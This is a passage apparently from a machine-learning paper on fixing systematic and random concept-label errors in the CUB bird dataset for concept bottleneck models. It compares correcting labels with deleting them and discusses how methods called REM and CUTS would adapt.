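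Correction also helps more than deletion when errors follow a rule. Suppose CUB's majority vote has wrongly marked "black wing" absent for all 30 training photographs of a species, and a reviewer finds ten of these errors. Deleting the ten entries leaves 20, all marked "absent", so a retrained model would learn the same mistake. Correcting them leaves 10 of the 30 marked "present". If the photographs look alike, *g* would learn a probability of about 33% for "black wing", which is better but still gives the wrong answer.

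Such an error resembles a trigger, because the remaining examples all support the same rule, but it is much easier to fix, since the rule is written in the table. After finding the same mistake in several photographs of one species, the reviewer can check the other 20 and correct them all. For random slips by annotators, which follow no such rule, the results with partial lists suggest that fine-tuning on a partly corrected dataset would recover some of the lost accuracy.

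The number of identified errors can also differ greatly between the two kinds of error in one concept. In the earlier example of a rare concept, 1,000 photographs had 190 false "present" labels and 10 false "absent" ones. A random check of 100 photographs would find about 19 false "present" labels and only one false "absent" label. A method that learns the pattern of errors from known examples, as REM does, would then have about one example of a missed feature to learn from. Checking extra photographs of species that normally have the feature would help find more.

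CUTS probably loses its main advantage with concept labels. In a ten-class task, a label drawn at random is wrong 90% of the time, so the operator can create wrong labels without knowing the right ones. A random yes-or-no concept label is wrong only half the time. To make every label wrong, the operator would have to know the correct answers, and could then fine-tune on those instead. The test for choosing α would also need changes, because it is designed for one predicted class per image rather than 112 separate concepts.

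After repairing *g* by any method, the operator should refit *f* and measure accuracy on the affected concepts, because class accuracy can hide a consistent mistake.
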